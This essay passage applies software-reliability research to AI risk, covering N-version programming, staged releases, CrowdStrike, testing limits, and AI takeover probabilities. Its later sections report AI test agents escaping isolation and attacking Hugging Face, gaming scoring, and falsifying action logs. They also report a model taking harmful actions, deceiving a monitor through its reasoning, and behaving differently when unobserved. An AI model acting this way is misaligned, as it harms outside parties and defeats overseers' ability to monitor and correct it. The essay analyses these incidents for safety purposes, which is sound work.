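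Adams could measure this because IBM charged by usage and so knew how much customers used their computers. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but notes that few public studies record usage. Later evidence agrees with the general pattern. According to *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), the failure probabilities of Adams's defects form a geometric progression, as do those in NASA studies and Siemens projects. If we rank defects by how often they cause failures, each causes a roughly constant fraction of the number caused by the one before. If that fraction were a half, the ten most troublesome defects would cause 99.9 per cent of all failures, however many others there were.

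Most failures are also mild. The survey gives two estimates, 3 per cent and 10 per cent, for the share of defects that make a whole program unusable. Even those defects are rarely catastrophic, because most programs can stop working without destroying anything.

### How systems contain a fault

Engineers can often design a system to stop safely when something goes wrong. Two separately written programs controlled Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg, and if their outputs differed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 also uses two programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that help the plane fly slowly. If the programs' outputs differ too much, the system disconnects and the crew follow a backup procedure.

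An aircraft cannot wait in flight as a train can at a red signal, so disconnecting the A310's system is safe only because the crew can manage without it. Ariane 5's paired guidance units also shut down when they detected an error, but the rocket could not fly without them.

Another method is to limit what the main program can do by itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a design for self-driving vehicles in which a checker can block the driving software's commands and a fallback can take over. The driving software may then make a dangerous decision without causing a crash, if the checker detects the danger.

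Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no bugs. Its developers instead had to show that it would fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed it. The other system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

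Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that Airbus flight controls with differently designed software as a backup had apparently never failed critically. In 2008, a poor method of filtering sensor data caused an accident on an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, but the filtering software had no such backup.

### When safeguards fail together

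If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they will fail together on only one input in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a small program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

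Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points, and more than one student forgot the same case.

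In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Using agents from different companies did not prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

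The most common mistake was in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, making the programs about three times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made them more than a thousand times as reliable, and the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests.

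Both experiments used one small problem, and the students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines, so the results may not apply to every system. Engineers also can't easily check whether failures are independent in a particular system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. This is a problem for any plan to have several AIs guard one another, because they could all make the same mistake without colluding.

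### The arithmetic of many bugs

Suppose a system has N bugs, each with a probability p of causing a catastrophe while the system is in use. If the bugs are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)ᴺ. By the rule of thumb of one defect per thousand lines, a ten-million-line program would have 10,000 bugs.

| Chance that a given bug causes a catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe with 100 bugs | Chance of no catastrophe with 10,000 bugs |
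|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% |

A system with 10,000 bugs can be safer than one with 100 if each of its bugs is much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy's first premise, that every large program has bugs, implies only that the number of bugs is above zero. The conclusion that a catastrophe is nearly certain also depends on each bug having a high enough chance of causing one.

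To cause a catastrophe, a bug has to produce an error, the error has to get past the safeguards, and the harm has to be catastrophic. If the chances of these steps are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then each bug has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and 10,000 such bugs leave a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe. But an AI that searched for bugs and for ways around its safeguards could make the first two steps almost certain. Each bug's chance of causing a catastrophe would then rise to about 1 in 1,000, and the same 10,000 bugs would almost certainly lead to one.

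The value of p also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A high threshold, such as the Office of Technology Assessment's 90 per cent loss of performance, makes p lower.

Developers can reduce the number of bugs without reducing the danger nearly as much. The 2016 survey describes three tools that found 81 per cent of the known defects in several Java projects but only 22 per cent of the most severe ones. Fixing everything the tools found would leave far fewer bugs, but a larger share of them would be severe.

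The calculation also changes if the bugs are not independent. Suppose an off switch has a 99 per cent chance of working, and if it works, no bug can cause a catastrophe. If it fails, each of the 10,000 bugs has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, so at least one almost certainly will. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of no catastrophe is now about 99 per cent instead of 37 per cent. Halving the chance that the switch fails would halve the chance of a catastrophe, but having half as many bugs would barely change it.

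### A hundred years without a catastrophe

Yampolskiy's challenge was to have zero bugs for a hundred years or more, but people could survive harmless bugs and need only avoid a catastrophic failure. If the risk of such a failure is the same every year, it has to be about 0.1 per cent a year to leave a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is only 37 per cent.

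The annual risk could change over time. If it started at 5 per cent and halved every year, people would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century, and most of the danger would fall in the first few years. If it started at 0.1 per cent and doubled every ten years, their chance of surviving the century would be about three in a million.

The risk from ordinary software tends to fall as people use and correct it. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculate how slowly the risk can fall in the worst case. Developers will probably find and remove a bug early if it often causes failures, while one that very rarely causes them may remain for years but adds little risk.

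Bugs that cause failures at an intermediate rate are the worst. If a bug causes failures at an average rate λ, its chance of remaining hidden after time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt), which reaches its maximum of 1/(et) when λ = 1/t. For N bugs, the expected failure rate is at most N/(et). With 100 bugs, that is at most one failure every 27 years on average after 1,000 years of combined use, and at most one every 272 years after 10,000.

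Bishop and Bloomfield compared this limit with test data from three programs that had 31 faults between them, and most of the intervals between failures were longer than the theory required. But the theory assumes that people correct each bug as soon as it causes a failure, which they cannot do if the failure kills them. It also assumes that conditions of use stay much the same or average out over time. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep becoming more capable until people can no longer defend themselves. If he is right, the yearly risk would rise.

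### Possible perfection

Littlewood and Rushby call a program "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. A metro program that sometimes displayed the wrong time but never let trains collide could be perfect in this sense. They call a program "possibly perfect" when people can't be certain that it is perfect but can estimate how likely that is.

The chance that such a program fails on a given occasion is at most the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect version would fail. For example, if the program has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect version would fail on 1 occasion in 1,000, the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000.

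This is much better over a long period than an ordinary failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance of surviving n occasions as

a + (1 − a)(1 − f)ⁿ

where a is the chance that the program is perfect and f is the chance that it fails on each occasion if it isn't. In the example, a is 0.99 and f is 0.001, so the chance of surviving a million occasions is still 99 per cent. A program that really did have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each time would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting as long.

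A program without a catastrophic bug can make any number of decisions safely, so the first part of the formula, a, does not shrink with time. This weakens Yampolskiy's point that an AI might make a billion decisions a second for a century. But his AI would also modify itself. If it replaced itself a hundred times, and each version independently had a 99 per cent chance of being perfect, the chance that all were perfect would be 37 per cent.

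*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cautiously estimates the chance that a program will run without failure over longer and longer periods of future use. The estimate falls towards the chance that the program is fault-free if it has never failed, and towards zero if it has. Since people have already made language models misbehave, perfection is a more plausible aim for a simple safeguard around a model than for the model itself.

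Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems like Sizewell B's, which combine a complicated program with a simple backup. If the complicated program fails 1 time in 1,000 and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most 1 in 100,000. These figures can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which input arrives, and a perfect backup handles even difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson showed that two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so another imperfect program is more likely to fail on it too.

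Littlewood and Rushby then add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement, which brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. Even if engineers made both systems a hundred times better, the total would only fall to about 1 in 100,000.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 showed how such a shared mistake can defeat several safeguards. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the "healthier" one gave the commands, but it had a fault that kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. A backup for an AI could fail for a similar reason if its designers used the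 same wrong idea of what counted as dangerous.

### When the fault is a goal

A pessimist can reply that a misaligned goal influences everything the AI does, whereas a bug may cause a failure only on a rare input. This is a strong objection to using Adams's study as reassurance. If an AI had the goal of taking power and was able to do so, the catastrophe would not depend on conditions that arise once in 5,000 years. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the chance of failure if imperfect would be close to one, so the chance of catastrophe would be close to the chance that the AI had such a goal.

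But this reply also makes the number of bugs much less important. A single dangerous goal could be fatal even if the program had no other faults, and might be absent even if it had thousands. The record of bugs in ordinary software is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a dangerous goal is. Yudkowsky at least offers a reason to expect one, which is that developers do not understand what forms inside a model during training.

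A fault that does harm in every situation is also usually easy to find. If one of the students' programs had been wrong on every input, it would have failed its first test. A misaligned goal could escape notice if the AI hid it, or if pursuing it looked like good work until the AI had more power. Suppose a hospital uses an AI whose goal is to shorten the waiting list. While the AI controls only appointments, it fills cancelled slots and everyone is pleased. When it also controls admissions, it pursues the same goal by refusing patients who need long treatment.

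The hospital's AI is misaligned but does not seek power, and staff could take admissions away from it once they noticed the problem. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its users may do a little harm in every conversation without resisting retraining. Such faults could become serious if millions of copies shared them and people were slow to notice, but there would usually be time to correct them.

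Pessimists answer that a sufficiently capable AI would find power useful for almost any long-term goal, and would have a reason to stop people from changing that goal. This argument is a good one for worrying about the hospital's AI if its successors can make long-term plans. It applies less well to flattery, which may be only a habit rather than a goal.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence is misaligned in some way, and that a power-seeking one would have an even chance of defeating its safeguards. The chance of a takeover is then 4.5 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5) if one in ten misaligned systems would seek power, and about 40 per cent if nine in ten would. Someone could therefore agree with Yampolskiy that the first superintelligence will almost certainly be flawed and still think it will probably not take over, though even a 4.5 per cent chance would be an enormous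 risk to take with everyone's lives.

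## What testing and staged release can establish in advance

Software companies expect to miss some bugs in testing, so many release a new version to a few users first. If AI developers could do the same, they would need to see trouble early and be able to undo it, but they might not need to prove that a model was safe or estimate how many of its bugs were fatal.

### How a staged release works

Suppose a company wants to update the software on ten million phones. In a staged release, it would:

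1. Send the update to a small group, perhaps 10,000 phones. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
2. Watch those phones for crashes and complaints, for long enough that slow problems have time to appear.
3. Widen the release to 100,000 phones and then a million, watching again each time.
4. Stop if something goes wrong, and put the old version back.

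If the update has a fault that affects one phone in 10,000, each phone has a 0.9999 chance of being unaffected. The chance that all 10,000 phones in the first group are unaffected is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the fault has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in that group. With 30,000 phones, it would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing.

Without a staged release, the fault would strike about 1,000 of the ten million phones. If the company catches the fault in the first group, it will strike only one or two phones. But if the company's monitoring detects only one failure in ten, the chance of catching the fault in the first group drops from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

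Suppose software for ten million phones is released first to 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one phone in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in that first group, but it would affect only about ten phones in all. Staged release therefore works well when the harm grows with the number of failures, but much less well when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Faults that a small group does not reveal

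The arithmetic assumes that the fault strikes each phone independently and that the company can undo the update. Some faults break these assumptions:

- **Scale:** If every updated phone contacts a central server once a minute instead of once an hour, the server may cope with 10,000 phones and collapse under ten million.
- **Date:** A program that mishandles 29 February will pass any trial held in autumn, then fail on every phone on the same day. Patriot's clock error was similar, since it grew with running time and a short trial would have shown little.
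- **Shared state:** The new version might save a family's calendar in a form that older versions damage when they open it. One updated phone could then spoil the calendar for relatives outside the first group, and putting the old version back would not restore it.
- **Withdrawal:** An update that stops a phone from connecting to the internet also stops it from receiving the correction, much as Viking 1's last update cut the lander off from its engineers.

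Engineers can test for some of these faults by setting a phone's clock forward or simulating millions of users, but they have to think of the fault first.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's program Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel and watches for attacks. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for. These files contain data, not code, and the company did not release them in stages.

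CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them caused the crashes:

1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the testers and the first few pattern files all used a wildcard for the 21st input, meaning that anything would match. Falcon therefore had no need to read it. The new feature passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and several pattern files worked normally on customers' computers.
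3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that gave a specific pattern for the 21st input. A program that checks such files approved it, because that program also assumed Falcon would have 21 inputs.
4. The next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on one of these channels, Falcon tried to read the missing input. It read past the end of its list into invalid memory, and the whole computer crashed.

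Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, the number of computers online was about 99 per cent of normal.

A staged release would almost certainly have prevented most of this damage. The fault affected almost every computer that received the file, so releasing it to a hundred computers first would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases each pattern file to a small group, then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when they receive the files. The drawback is that customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

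Five months of normal use had not revealed the fault, because nobody had used the 21st input. Ariane 5's guidance code had a good record for much the same reason. A long trial tests software under the conditions that occur during it, and even a change to a data file can create new ones.

### How long a failure-free test must run

Before anyone depends on a system that must never fail badly, its developers want strong evidence that it won't. The obvious way to get that evidence is to run the system for a long time and see whether it fails.

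If a system fails at random at an average rate of r times an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). This falls to 5 per cent when rt is about 3. So if a system runs for 3/r hours without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below r.

| Failure rate to be ruled out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months |
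| 1 in a million hours | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would still take 34 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

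They also considered whether programmers could reach the goal sooner by correcting bugs as they found them. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input was 98 per cent after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to get the program down to a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years by itself. (The match with the table is a coincidence.)

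Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to see a failure within about 16 days of testing, even at this level of reliability. But an aircraft's flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so testers can't save much time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running for a million more is about 0.1 per cent.

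People usually know more than this, for example that the same company has built similar programs before. Littlewood and Strigini found that such knowledge also adds less confidence than we might hope. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, provided the new project resembles the old ones.

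These limits concern what people can know in advance, not how well a system will work. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Nobody could have established this by testing a switch for a few months. The limits therefore strongly support Parnas's complaint that nobody would have good reason to trust missile-defence software.

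Some engineers are more optimistic about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit for all software. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But when a simulation shows billions of successes, the main doubt is whether it is realistic and whether the program checking the results can detect a failure.

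### How aviation certifies what it cannot measure

Civil aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's critical systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even that rate would leave about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But the requirement excludes software faults. For software, regulators have relied on the document DO-178B, and later its successor, which set out how developers should write and check their programs. The required checks become stricter as the possible harm increases.

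In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that DO-178B in effect required a very low chance of failure, acknowledged that nobody could prove it, and relied on a method that was not good enough. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used their argument to defend the rules, reasoning that regulators can hardly require an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that people should then admit how uncertain they are, and complained that after twenty years the industry had collected little evidence of how well the recommended practices work.

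The Airbus A320 was among the first airliners to depend on software to fly. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified it even though, according to *Design for Validation*, an official there admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. Airbus flight controls have since performed well, which suggests that the risk was small, but nobody could measure it beforehand.

Aviation can take such risks because society survives its crashes. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines correct the rest of the fleet, so years of ordinary flying work rather like a long staged release. Such correction would not be possible after a failed first critical try, because the failure would be irrecoverable.

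### When an AI is first deployed

A new AI model's first deployment may happen inside the company that built it, before the public release begins. The company's staff have usually been using the model for some time by then. They may let it write code, run experiments and work for hours on the company's computers, often with more access and fewer restrictions than any customer would get. Offering the model to a few customers before everyone else may therefore not be enough to follow the four steps.

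Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has started to treat internal use as a separate stage of deployment. It ran a new 24-hour alignment review of a model called Mythos Preview before letting its staff use agents based on the model more widely. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while the company was monitoring internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had been most concerned about long tasks involving networks, which are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

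Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but that its skill with software made it better at getting around restrictions. A model can therefore misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous when it does.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further stage, a trial period in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring outside evaluators inside AI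 companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Fourteen days is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If Anthropic ran 1,000 copies of a model throughout the wait and saw no serious failure, it would have 336,000 hours of evidence. By the 3/r rule, it could be 95 per cent confident that each copy would fail seriously less than once in 112,000 hours on average. But if a million copies later ran at once, a rate just below that limit would mean a serious failure about every seven minutes. The calculation assumes that the copies do the same kind of work during the wait as afterwards and do not behave better because people are watching.

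### When tests reached the outside world

Several AI models broke out of their tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

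OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Staged releases to customers, however careful, therefore could not have caught the problem.

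Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

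On a hopeful reading, these tests served their purpose by exposing dangerous behaviour while people could still recover from it. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It has since added tests for this behaviour and improved its monitoring.

On a pessimistic reading, the tests were uncontrolled deployments. The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. Nobody had limited the exposure to a small group, and the developers were not watching closely enough to stop it. Anthropic did not find one of its incidents, which happened in January, until August. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it checked. Developers rely on such records to decide whether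 to continue a staged release.

Both readings are right about the events, but the pessimistic one matters more for a first critical try. The tests did not contain the models, and people recovered because the models could do only limited damage. A model capable of irreversible harm might have caused it in the same test, as Yampolskiy warned. One of METR's investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the OpenAI incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

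Better isolation would reduce this danger considerably. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolating a test is an ordinary engineering task, and developers can check the isolation before they start. They would still need to know whether a model's behaviour in isolation predicts its behaviour outside.

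### From weaker and watched models to stronger ones

Christiano expects experiments on weaker AIs to teach people a great deal about stronger ones. Anthropic's investigation offers some support for this. Anthropic identified two main problems, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Both problems had appeared in milder forms in Anthropic's earlier tests. In a simulated business, for example, a model called Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

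Anthropic therefore knew what kind of fault to look for, but not how serious it could become. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. The failure occurred in that untested combination, as it did with CrowdStrike's 21st input.

Extending the trend from earlier models would not have helped much either. Biased reasoning had generally become less common from one Claude model to the next, but Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in the worst incident, did unusually badly. When Anthropic simulated part of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time.

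The newer models' improvement might be real. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. But in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might have behaved better in the simulation because they recognised a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

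Anthropic also has more direct evidence that observation can change what a model reports. When investigators questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. During the incident, it had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that they were real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in the company's later tests.

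Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task too hard, and Anthropic could study the fault because the model did not hide what it did. None of this shows that the model was behaving well in order to gain power later, as the thief does in Yudkowsky's trustee analogy. But the investigation shows that a model's account of itself can be a poor guide to its actions, even without a long-term plan to deceive.

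How much we can learn about a stronger model by testing a weaker one probably depends on how much weaker it is. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, in an earlier essay, compared studying alignment in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria. Those models could not act as coherent agents, so experiments on them could reveal little about what a coherent agent would do wrong. Today's models can, which makes experiments on them far more informative and also more dangerous.

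Developers can make their predictions more reliable by making each new model only a little stronger than the last and taking time to study it. But small steps would not expose a model that was waiting to misbehave until it could succeed.
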